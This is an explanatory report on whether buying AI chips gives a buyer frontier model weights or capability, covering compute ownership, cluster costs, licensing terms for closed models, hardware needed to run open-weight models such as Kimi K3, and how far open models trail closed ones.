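# Whether buying AI chips gives access to frontier model weights or frontier capability

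## What a buyer of AI chips owns

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic that artificial intelligence models depend on, and a cluster is a set of these chips wired together to share one calculation. A company, state or private group that buys a cluster gets computing capacity, or "compute", but not a leading AI model. The weights, the learned numbers that make up such a model, are a separate asset held by the developer that trained it. What the buyer can do with the cluster depends on the cluster's size and on whether the buyer also has engineers, data, money, a licence, or a model that somebody else has published.

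### Weights, training and the units of compute

A language model is a very long formula containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are random before training. Training software has the model predict the next word in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. A training run repeats this over a huge body of text and produces a file containing the trained weights. That file and the code to run it make up the model, and anyone who has both can run it on suitable hardware without asking the developer.

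Running a finished model to get answers or actions is called inference. It leaves the weights as they are.

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached by a given date. Most developers of frontier models keep them closed, meaning that they keep the weights private and let customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has posted for anyone to download.

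Engineers measure the total computation in a training run in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. IFP, a US think tank, estimates that an iPhone 12 would need more than 60,000 years to train GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023.

Clusters contain different makes and generations of chip, so comparing them takes a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), after Nvidia's H100 chip. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks the world's AI hardware, gives the formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology*:

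H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit FLOP per second of each chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

A chip's H100 equivalent (H100e) is its peak 8-bit speed divided by the H100's. "8-bit" is a compact number format that, as far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs use. Nvidia's newer GB200 chip counts as about 2.5 H100e and Amazon's Trainium2 as about 0.66, so a cluster of GB200s rated at a million H100e has only about 400,000 physical chips. The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI cautions that chips have different strengths and weaknesses, and two clusters with the same H100e can differ in memory, in the speed of the links between chips, and in how much of the peak they reach in practice.

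### Owning, using, holding and having access

News of a large chip purchase tends to run four things together.

Owning chips means having title to the hardware and the right to use it, rent it out or sell it. Using chips means running one's own work on them, whoever owns them. Holding weights means having a copy of the file that contains them. Having access to a model means sending requests to somebody else's machines and getting answers, on terms that the provider can change.

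A person can have access to a frontier model, hold model weights or own AI chips without having the other two. Someone with a laptop and a subscription can use a frontier model without owning an AI chip. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model holds its weights but may have no hardware to run them on. An owner of chips may never run a model. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a study of how the industry pays for its data centres, reports that outside investors increasingly own the buildings and power equipment that AI companies use, and are beginning to own the chips as well.

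The chips at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, have one owner and several users. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, they belong to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the AI unit of SpaceX. SpaceXAI uses them, as do the coding company Cursor and Anthropic, a rival developer that leases capacity there. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, so its customers can send requests and receive answers but do not get the weights, however much they pay.

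For many purposes, access to a frontier model through its provider is enough. A firm that wants the model to write software can start right away, without a cluster of its own. But without a copy of the weights, it cannot remove the model's safeguards, keep using the model after the provider cuts it off, or work unobserved by the provider. Who holds the weights therefore matters separately from who can use the model.

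### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The largest owners of AI chips and the leading AI developers overlap only partly, which suggests that owning chips does not bring frontier weights with it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70% of the world's AI compute to five American companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone owns the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad.

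Epoch AI gets a different result when it counts the chips developers use rather than own. The table gives its estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025, from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026). The estimates cover research, training and inference together.

| Developer | Compute in use, end of 2025 (median, H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Where the chips come from |
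|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own data centres |

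Cloud partners own "virtually all" of the hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Yet these two companies develop some of the strongest models in the world, while Oracle and CoreWeave, which own chips that OpenAI rents, are not among the five developers. Google owns the chips that its own laboratory uses and rents others to Anthropic, a direct competitor of that laboratory.

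The estimates vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted that into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave a similar result, 1.64 million H100e. The Anthropic estimate relies on a weaker source, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Rapid growth late in the year or cheaper chips could explain the gap, and Epoch AI gives this estimate a wider margin of error. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Epoch AI knows roughly how many chips the parent companies own but has to guess how many go to the labs. DeepMind's share of Google's working chips could be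 between a third and two thirds.

So the ranking of the top two is uncertain. The finding about ownership is much more certain, because it is based on how OpenAI and Anthropic obtain their compute, and even a large error in the number of chips would not change it.

Much AI compute also lies outside these companies. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million of these were installed and running. The five medians in the table add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the installed total. The rest served other cloud customers, smaller developers, and systems such as those that choose social media ads and posts. A company's chip count is also a poor guide to its frontier work. Epoch AI estimates that only about half of Meta's working chips served its frontier laboratory.

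Even a frontier developer uses much of its compute to serve customers. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the other half for inference. All these totals are also a year old, and the industry is growing fast. OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending.

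### Five example clusters and their prices

A purchase can range from two servers to a campus that uses as much power as a city. Five sizes that span this range are 16, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 H100e.

Colossus 2 is an example of what AI computing power costs at the largest scale. Epoch AI's August 2026 estimate put the site at 1.112 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with computing equipment drawing 946 megawatts, at an estimated capital cost of $35.8 billion, or about $32,000 per H100e. By 28 October, the site had grown to about 1.475 million H100e and 1,246 megawatts, according to a newer Epoch AI estimate based on satellite images (Winer, *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*, 2026).

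| Example cluster (H100e) | Physical chips, if GB200 | IT power | Cost at $32,000 per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 or 7 | 14 kilowatts | $0.5 million |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0.85 megawatts | $32 million |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 8.5 megawatts | $320 million |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 85 megawatts | $3.2 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 850 megawatts | $32 billion |

For scale, OpenAI used about 100,000 H100e in total at the end of 2023. A million H100e is more than SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025 and somewhat less than Anthropic used then.

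The $32,000 is an estimate, because SpaceX's invoices are not public. Epoch AI multiplies a site's IT power by a flat $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. Because the rate is flat, the estimated cost per H100e is nearly the same at every stage of Colossus 2's growth, and this consistency is not evidence of what SpaceX paid.

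Van Nieuwerburgh independently estimates that a 200-megawatt training campus with about 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips costs $8.2 billion. At 72 chips to a rack and about 2.5 H100e to a chip, that is about 213,000 H100e at roughly $38,000 each, a fifth above the figure from Colossus 2. The difference would matter to a lender, but hardly to someone who wants to know whether a given budget buys a thousand H100e or a hundred thousand.

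In both estimates, IT equipment accounts for about two thirds of the cost. A slide deck from Columbia Business School divides the IT equipment cost of a 200-megawatt site into 70% for servers with AI chips, 15% for networking, 7% for storage, 5% for racks and their assembly, and 3% for ordinary processors. These items are all hardware, so a buyer who also wants a frontier model has to find and pay for it separately.

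Small buyers face different prices. About $10,000 of the $32,000 per H100e pays for the site, but a buyer of 16 H100e doesn't need to build one, because two servers with eight H100s each can go into an existing machine room or rented data centre space. At Epoch AI's rate of about $22,000 per H100e for servers and networking, that cluster would cost about $350,000. However, the rate reflects very large purchases, and someone ordering two servers doesn't have the same bargaining power. The newest equipment also comes in large units. One rack of 72 GB300 chips costs about $4 million and is equivalent to about 180 H100e, more than ten times what this buyer wants. Half a million dollars is therefore a reasonable rough estimate for the smallest cluster, though the actual price could be well above or below it. A buyer of 1,000 H100e, or five or six such racks, can choose from the same products as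 the largest buyers, but still without their discounts.

Costs vary more when renting is included. In August 2025, according to a survey that Epoch AI cites, three-year contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, depending on the chip, or about $180,000 to $225,000 a year for 16 H100e. Shorter contracts usually cost more per hour, and longer ones can cost less. Google, which designs its own chips and pays no cloud company's margin, may get an H100e-hour for under a dollar. Prices also move with demand, and they rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. A group that needs a cluster for only a few months would pay less to rent one than to buy it.

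### Five ways to hold a capable model

Once the chips are running, their owner can come to hold a capable model in five ways. Each calls for its own check.

- Train one from scratch. The cluster has to be large enough to finish the run in a tolerable time, and the owner needs data, skilled staff and working methods besides.
- Download an open-weight model. This takes enough memory to run the model, and the ceiling is the best model that anyone has published.
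- License a closed one. A developer would have to agree to put a copy of its weights under the buyer's control, so the thing to read is the contract.
- Distil one, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The buyer needs access to the stronger model as well as a cluster, and ends up with an approximation of it.
- Steal one. The thief has to get past the developer's security, and needs chips only afterwards, to run the copy.

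A group with 1,000 H100e could also combine these by downloading an open-weight model and training it further on a closed model's answers. This takes far less compute than training a model from scratch.

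## Whether a contract gives the cluster's owner a model's weights

The first and easiest check on a chip purchase is to read the contract. An ordinary agreement to buy servers covers only hardware and the software that makes it work, so any right to a closed model's weights has to come from a separate agreement with the developer.

Agreements between developers and hardware owners differ a lot in what they give the owner. The table ranks four common arrangements, starting with the one that gives the owner least.

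| Arrangement | What the hardware owner gets | Owner's rights to the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting a tenant's model | Rent | None | SpaceX and Anthropic |
| Reselling access through a cloud service | A product to sell | None from the resale itself | Clouds that offer OpenAI's products |
| Running a closed model on its own machines, under the developer's control | Answers from a model on the premises | None, or only what the developer allows | Google's Gemini on customers' servers |
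| Licensing the model itself | A right to run it and build on it | Yes, within the contract's limits | Microsoft and OpenAI |

### Hosting a model and reselling access to it

A tenant has to load a model's weights into the chips' memory to run it, so an owner such as SpaceX may have Anthropic's frontier weights inside its building. But renting out a machine gives the owner no right to the tenant's files. If the owner ends the lease or cuts the power, the tenant has to stop work there, but the owner does not get the model.

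A cloud company that sells access to a developer's model may still have no right to keep or alter the model. Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, a partner that resells Google's software for a customer to run may not deliver the software itself unless Google specifically instructs it to. Otherwise, the partner must send the customer to a Google address to download it.

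Even the owner of a very large cluster may still rely on other companies' models. Microsoft is one of the five largest owners of AI compute, yet it has added Anthropic's Claude models to parts of its Copilot assistant, according to *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026).

### Gemini on a customer's own servers

Secrecy rules or laws about where data may be stored prevent some organisations from sending their data to an outside cloud. Google offers them Gemini, its family of closed models, on their own premises through Google Distributed Cloud, which Google Cloud describes as a fully managed service. It comes in a connected version and an "air-gapped" version with no link to the internet. Installations range from a single server to hundreds of racks, and customers can buy the Nvidia systems from Google or other sellers. Dell's *A Partnership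 Made for Data Control* advertises Gemini on Dell servers with "a single, predictable per-server license".

In this arrangement, the buyer owns chips that run a leading developer's model. Dell's word "license" could mislead, because Google's terms for the air-gapped version license the ordinary software in the package but not the generative models on its AI platform. The customer may use the ordinary software for as long as the subscription lasts and make backup copies of it. Google treats the generative models as a service and provides them only with installations that it operates. The customer reaches them through a programming interface and "may not download any part of such models". The customer can therefore run Gemini but has no right to read or copy its weights.

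Google also requires the customer to protect the models from the customer's own staff. Only a small number of people with a legitimate need may access the machines that store the models. The customer must keep those machines in secured rooms, log who uses them, restrict external storage devices, and tell Google promptly about any breach.

Google allows its software only on hardware that comes with the product or on systems it has approved in writing. Someone who already owns 1,000 H100e therefore can't assume that Google would put Gemini on them.

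In at least one version, the server itself enforces the restrictions. According to the article *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, a customer with physical possession of the server still cannot extract or inspect the weights. The server has to reconnect briefly through a private channel to receive a new version of Gemini, so a customer that never reconnects keeps the original model as newer ones are released.

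Cirrascale, a cloud company that supplies Gemini in this way, advertises it under the heading "Gemini, On Your Terms". The customer chooses where the model runs and whether the machine has an internet connection, but Google decides nearly everything else.

### OpenAI's models on the Venado supercomputer

Google's standard terms give governments no special treatment, but governments can negotiate. The United States government runs a closed model on its own supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico.

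Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer was running o3, an OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before it answers. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper superchips, each of which combines a general-purpose processor with an AI chip of the same generation as the H100. It is therefore equivalent to very roughly 2,500 H100e, between the second and third example sizes. Venado had moved to a classified network earlier that year. Researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, all National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) laboratories, share the machine. Their work on it includes studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats.

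The laboratory's Venado supercomputer dates from 2024, and in its first year scientists used it for research on materials, disease and the power grid. OpenAI's models came later, through a partnership with the company, and ran on chips the laboratory already had.

It is much less clear who controls the weights. The models run on Venado's own chips, so the weights must be on the machine in some form, perhaps encrypted. But the announcements from Los Alamos and NNSA (2025) do not explain whether laboratory staff can open or copy the files, whether OpenAI's employees operate the installation, or whether the laboratories must eventually delete the models. Nor does OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), published in December. It is also a little unclear which models are included. Los Alamos names o3, while NNSA refers to "o-series" models and OpenAI to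 "advanced reasoning models".

Venado is good evidence that a closed model can run on a government's own classified machine, but it doesn't show either way whether the government can keep the model. OpenAI says it "deployed" models on Venado, but a model can be deployed without giving the machine's owner any right to the weights, as Google does with Gemini. Los Alamos may or may not have the same restrictions as a Gemini customer.

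### Licences to the model itself

A licence to a model's weights may not let a cluster's owner run the model on that cluster. In November 2026, Microsoft announced licences for the weights of its own MAI models. Customers may run them only in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to Dobler (2026), in *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*. Each customer gets a version adapted to its needs, and Microsoft does not publish the weights. The licence can suit a company that wants a cheaper model, but not one that wants to run the model on its own chips. AT&T cut its costs to a fiftieth, according to Maldonado (2026), in *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure*. A Gemini customer, by contrast, has the model on its own premises but has no licence to the weights.

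Microsoft's own licence from OpenAI goes much further, and is probably the strongest publicly known case of a hardware owner with rights to another company's closed frontier models. Under the agreement OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, Microsoft has intellectual property (IP) rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. These rights cover models developed after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely the point at which AI matches people across most kinds of work. The companies require "appropriate safety guardrails" for those models but don't define the term.

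Microsoft's rights to "research IP", meaning the confidential methods that OpenAI uses to develop its models, end earlier. They last until an independent panel of experts verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first.

Under the agreement, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's model weights and to the code that runs them. OpenAI lists model weights, model architecture, and the code for inference and fine-tuning among the things that research IP does not include. Microsoft keeps its rights to everything on that list, and the earlier end date for research IP doesn't apply to them.

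Models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use count as research IP, and Microsoft could lose its rights to them years before it loses its rights to the models OpenAI sells. This matters for access to frontier weights because a developer's most capable model may be unreleased.

Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement on 27 April 2026. Microsoft still has its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can grant similar rights to others. Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention research IP, and it is unclear whether the 2030 date still applies.

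### What Microsoft gave for its licence

Microsoft's rights come from a long partnership in which it was both an investor and a supplier. It put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026), and Malik puts its total investment at more than $13 billion. By October 2025 this had become a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. That month Microsoft also supported the conversion of OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation. At $32,000 per H100e, $13 billion would buy about 400,000 H100e, four times the example cluster of 100,000, but the purchase would give the buyer no claim on OpenAI's models.

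Microsoft has supplied OpenAI with computing for years too, but OpenAI pays for it. In the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI committed to buying a further $250 billion of Azure services. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) cites Microsoft's annual report, which records $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including revenue-sharing payments. OpenAI owed Microsoft another $6 billion at the end of that year. The developer therefore pays the chips' owner for hardware, which doesn't fit the idea that buying chips brings a model's weights with it.

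Oracle and CoreWeave also supply OpenAI, but neither can have held the same rights as Microsoft before April 2026, because Microsoft's rights were exclusive until then. Supplying OpenAI with chips was evidently not enough to give a company those rights.

The terms have also changed over time. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to provide OpenAI's compute. In April 2026 it gave up exclusivity and stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, up to a cap. With exclusivity gone, another company could now try to negotiate its own licence. A large cluster might help it bargain with a developer that is short of compute, but the developer would still have to agree.

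### Four questions to ask of a contract

Sellers use words such as "licence", "on-premises" and "deployed" for very different arrangements, so it is more reliable to ask who can copy the weights, who can modify them, who can switch the model off, and what happens when the contract ends.

The first question is whether the contract lets the customer copy the weights, because someone who is free to copy them and run them anywhere no longer depends on one machine or one provider. One clue is whether the developer supplies the model as software or as a service. Google's terms include one possible route to a copy. If a service lets customers export a Google model that they have fine-tuned (trained further on their own data), Google licenses the exported model as software. However, Google bans downloading any part of its generative models, which suggests that Gemini customers can't use this route.

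The right to modify a model can be narrow. A Google customer has sole use of any version it fine-tunes, but Google owns the intellectual property in that version. Google does not claim to own an "adapter", a small add-on that the customer trains with its own data, except for any Google property inside it. However, an adapter is of little use without the model it was made for. Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's fine-tuning code as well as to the weights, which allows much deeper changes. But the October 2025 agreement limits how much compute Microsoft may put into a model if it uses OpenAI's intellectual property to pursue AGI before OpenAI has declared AGI. OpenAI described the limits as much larger than the systems that trained the leading models of the time.

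Contracts may also restrict how a customer uses a model's answers. Google forbids customers from using those answers to create or improve similar models. Microsoft, by contrast, distilled OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 to make its Phi models, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Microsoft strikes out on its own*.

Control over shutting off a model is partly legal and partly physical. Google may suspend a customer's use immediately if it suspects that the customer is trying to extract a model or build a competing product. This is harder to enforce on a machine with no outside connection, but the single-server version of Gemini shuts down when someone tampers with it, and the customer must then return it to the supplier. OpenAI probably can't remotely shut off a model on Venado's classified network. It is not public whether OpenAI has another way to do so or a contractual right to demand a shutdown.

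When a Google contract ends, the customer must stop using Google's models and delete them from every system it can reach. Governments must do the same unless they have negotiated other terms. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032, and neither company has announced what Microsoft must do after that with any copies it holds or with the models it has built from them.

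## Which existing models a cluster can run

A buyer can download an open-weight model without negotiating a contract with its developer, though some licences limit commercial use. The remaining constraint is the cluster's hardware, which needs enough memory to hold the model and determines how much work the cluster can do with it.

### Why running a model takes less than training it

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is large enough to test the limits of a small cluster. According to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's official description of the model, it has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word).

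Generating a token requires one multiplication and one addition for each of those 104 billion weights, or about 2 × 10^11 FLOP. A text the length of a novel therefore requires about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a smaller model that Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. K3 could generate around 200 million novel-length texts with the same amount of computation.

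Training also takes much more memory per weight than running a model. The software has to store each weight, the latest correction to it, and usually running averages of earlier corrections, often at a higher precision than the finished model needs. Running a model requires memory only for the weights and the conversations in progress.

### How much memory a model needs

A rough formula gives the minimum:

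memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + conversations × working memory per conversation

The bytes per parameter depend on precision. A weight takes two bytes at 16 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. Lower precision rounds each weight to one of fewer possible values, which saves memory but can make the answers worse. Moonshot trained K3 to tolerate 4-bit weights during the later stages of its training, so the weights it published are already compact:

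2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

The formula has to use all 2.8 trillion of K3's weights, even though K3 uses only 104 billion of them for each token. Those 104 billion would take up 52 gigabytes and fit on a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, but K3 uses different weights for different tokens. K3 is a "mixture-of-experts" model. Nearly every layer contains 896 small networks, or experts, and a routing step picks 16 of them for each token. The choice changes from token to token and from layer to layer, and the software can't know it in advance, so all 896 have to be in the chips' memory. An owner can keep the idle experts in a server's ordinary memory or on disk, but each token then has to wait while the software copies the right experts to the chips, which makes the model very slow.

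The real file is somewhat larger than 1.4 terabytes, at 1.56 terabytes according to a user who posted test results on Moonshot AI's download page for K3. It is larger because the experts' 4-bit weights also need a shared scaling factor for every 32 weights, and the other 2% or so of the weights take 16 bits each.

The cluster also needs working memory. As a model generates text, the software stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. In most models this store grows with each token. K3 limits the growth by keeping a fixed-size record in 69 of its 93 layers, so only the other 24 keep a record that grows.

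Long conversations still take up a lot of memory. The user who posted the results ran K3 on 16 Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. The weights took about 103 gigabytes per chip, and the software set aside just under 8 gigabytes per chip for the part of working memory that grows with conversation length. That was enough for about 309,000 tokens in total, or three conversations of 100,000 tokens, which is less than a third of the million tokens K3 can in principle handle in a single conversation.

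### Whether 16 H100e are enough

The smallest example cluster is close to the minimum size needed to hold K3, so whether the model fits depends on which chips the cluster contains. In the table, each GB200 or GB300 counts as 2.5 H100e, and each H200 counts as one. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips in 16 H100e | Total memory | Room for K3's 1.56 TB? |
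|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 16 | 1.28 TB | No |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 2.26 TB | Yes |
| GB200 | about 186 GB | 6 | 1.1 TB | No |
| GB300 | about 280 GB | 6 | 1.7 TB | On paper, with little to spare |

In practice, six GB300s are probably too few. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, sets the minimum at eight B300s or GB300s, or 16 of the previous-generation B200s or GB200s. Eight GB300s are about 20 H100e and would cost roughly $440,000 at the rack price of about $4 million for 72 chips. An owner of H100s would need at least 20 to hold the weights, and more likely 24 or 32, because the chips usually come in servers of eight.

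A buyer with 16 H100s should be able to fit a compressed version of K3. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, which compresses the experts' weights to 2.5 bits each, fits on a single server whose eight H200s have 1.13 terabytes of memory, and 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes. Rounding the weights this coarsely may reduce quality, so the buyer should test the compressed model on the intended work first.

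A cluster can also run a smaller model, such as Qwen3-235B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in July 2025. Its 235 billion parameters take up 235 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so four H100s can hold one copy and 16 can hold four. The model scored 145.8 on Epoch AI's general index of capability, slightly above the 144.7 of Claude Opus 4.1, a closed model that Anthropic released in August 2025.

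Moonshot has since published the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which also has 2.8 trillion parameters (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article by 问舟 (2026) on the Chinese news site IT Home, describes it as K3 with further training and some redesigned layers, and gives the same 104 billion active parameters. The article puts the weights at about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits or 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits, but Moonshot's download page is tagged "8-bit precision". If most of the published weights take 8 bits, they total about 2.8 terabytes, more than even 16 H200s could hold without further compression. The size of the actual files is worth checking before buying hardware for a particular model.

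### From holding a model to serving users

A cluster that can hold a model may still run it too slowly, or for too few people. To generate one token, the chips have to read every active weight from memory. With a single user, reading the weights takes much longer than the arithmetic, so the ceiling on speed is roughly:

tokens per second = memory read per second ÷ size of the active weights

K3's active weights take about 140 gigabytes, because around half of them are outside the experts and are stored at 16 bits each. Eight GB300s can together read roughly 64 terabytes a second, which gives a ceiling of about 450 tokens a second. vLLM measured 111 tokens a second, partly because the chips have to exchange results at every layer before starting the next.

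Adding chips hardly speeds up output for a single user. When vLLM doubled the number of chips to 16, the speed rose only from 111 to 118 tokens a second. Speculative decoding raised the speed on 16 chips much more, to 370 tokens a second. In this software method, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and K3 checks all of them in one pass.

Serving many users' requests together, in a batch, is far more efficient because the chips can read a weight once and use it for all of them. In the test on 16 H200s, one request at a time produced 16.8 tokens a second. With 54 requests at once, the total rose almost ninefold, to 147 tokens a second, while the typical wait for an answer roughly doubled, from 28 seconds to 60. A batch of four produced less than twice as much as a single request, probably because different requests need different experts, so the requests in a small batch share few weights.

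vLLM reports more than 2,000 tokens per second per chip for K3 with large batches on GB300s, against about 14 per chip when eight chips serve one user. The higher figure may include tokens that the model reads as well as those it generates, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, the difference in cost is enormous. At the August 2025 rents of $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, a GB300 costs between $3 and $4 an hour. A million tokens would then cost around $70 for the single user and around 50 cents in large batches. A company that buys a small cluster for a handful of employees may therefore pay much more per answer than a cloud provider running the same model.

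The number of copies of K3 a cluster can run depends on how many chips each copy uses. Northflank, a cloud hosting company, says Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips per copy for serving the public, well above the minimum needed to hold the weights. The table covers both cases.

| Example cluster (H100e) | Minimum copies on H200s (16 chips each) | Minimum copies on GB300s (8 chips each) | Groups of 64 GB300s |
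|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 62 | 50 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 625 | 500 | 62 |
| 100,000 | 6,250 | 5,000 | 625 |
| 1,000,000 | 62,500 | 50,000 | 6,250 |

The last column understates a cluster's capacity, because a group of 64 chips has far more room for conversations and can handle larger batches. Total output depends more on the number of chips and the size of the batches than on the number of copies. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, the 400 GB300s in a cluster of 1,000 H100e would process up to 800,000 tokens a second, however the owner divides them into copies.

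A cluster that costs about $32 million can serve a leading open-weight model to a large organisation. It could also serve a closed model of the same size if somebody stole the model's weights.

### Why H100e is a poor guide to inference

The two tests of K3 suggest that H100e, a unit of peak arithmetic, can be a misleading guide to inference speed. Sixteen H200s (16 H100e) generated 16.8 tokens a second for one user, while eight GB300s (about 20 H100e) generated 111. The GB300 cluster was more than six times as fast with only about 25% more H100e. However, the tests used different software, and the H200 results come from one tester just after K3's release. That tester attributes most of the slowness to the 4-bit weights, which GB300s can process directly but H200s have to convert first.

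Measuring in H100e can also make a cluster look weaker than it is. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, within American export limits. It has only about 15% of the H100's 8-bit speed but 96 gigabytes of memory. Twenty-four H20s count as fewer than four H100e, but their combined 2.3 terabytes of memory is enough to hold K3, which does not fit on 16 H100s.

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on arithmetic (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applies the index to chip sales and estimates that the world's capacity for "agentic" inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Computing capacity in 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. By this measure, an average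 H100e could do about 75% more agentic inference at the end of that year than at the start.

H100e is still useful for estimating what a cluster can train. For inference, the relevant details are which chips the cluster contains, how much memory they have, and how fast they run the model the buyer wants to use.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A buyer who can run the best open-weight model gets roughly the capability that the best closed models had some months earlier. Estimates of that lag range from two to ten months, depending on the test and how researchers measure it.

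The most recent estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is one of the shortest. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier.

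By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Its score had not changed, but another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag for a buyer is therefore shortest on release day and grows by a day every day until the next strong release.

The lag is also longer for anyone who won't use a Chinese model. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model on 3 December, was 177 days behind. But it is much smaller than K3. Raschka lists it at 1.1 trillion parameters, which at 8 bits each would just fit on 16 H100s.

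Epoch AI, which averages over a longer period, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. An Epoch AI study from October 2025 had put the gap at three months and about 7 points. The four-month figure may make the gap sound smaller than it is. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also calculates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points takes about seven months. The scores are also uncertain. In the May data, the margin of error for a single model is often around 10 points wide, which is more than the gap itself.

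Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It concludes that both kinds of model can do tasks of less than eight hours, and that they differ on longer ones. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's, which uses a different kind of data.

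A comparison across 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models lagged closed models by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are kept secret. For each benchmark, the researchers set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model to pass each threshold and the first open-weight model to do so.

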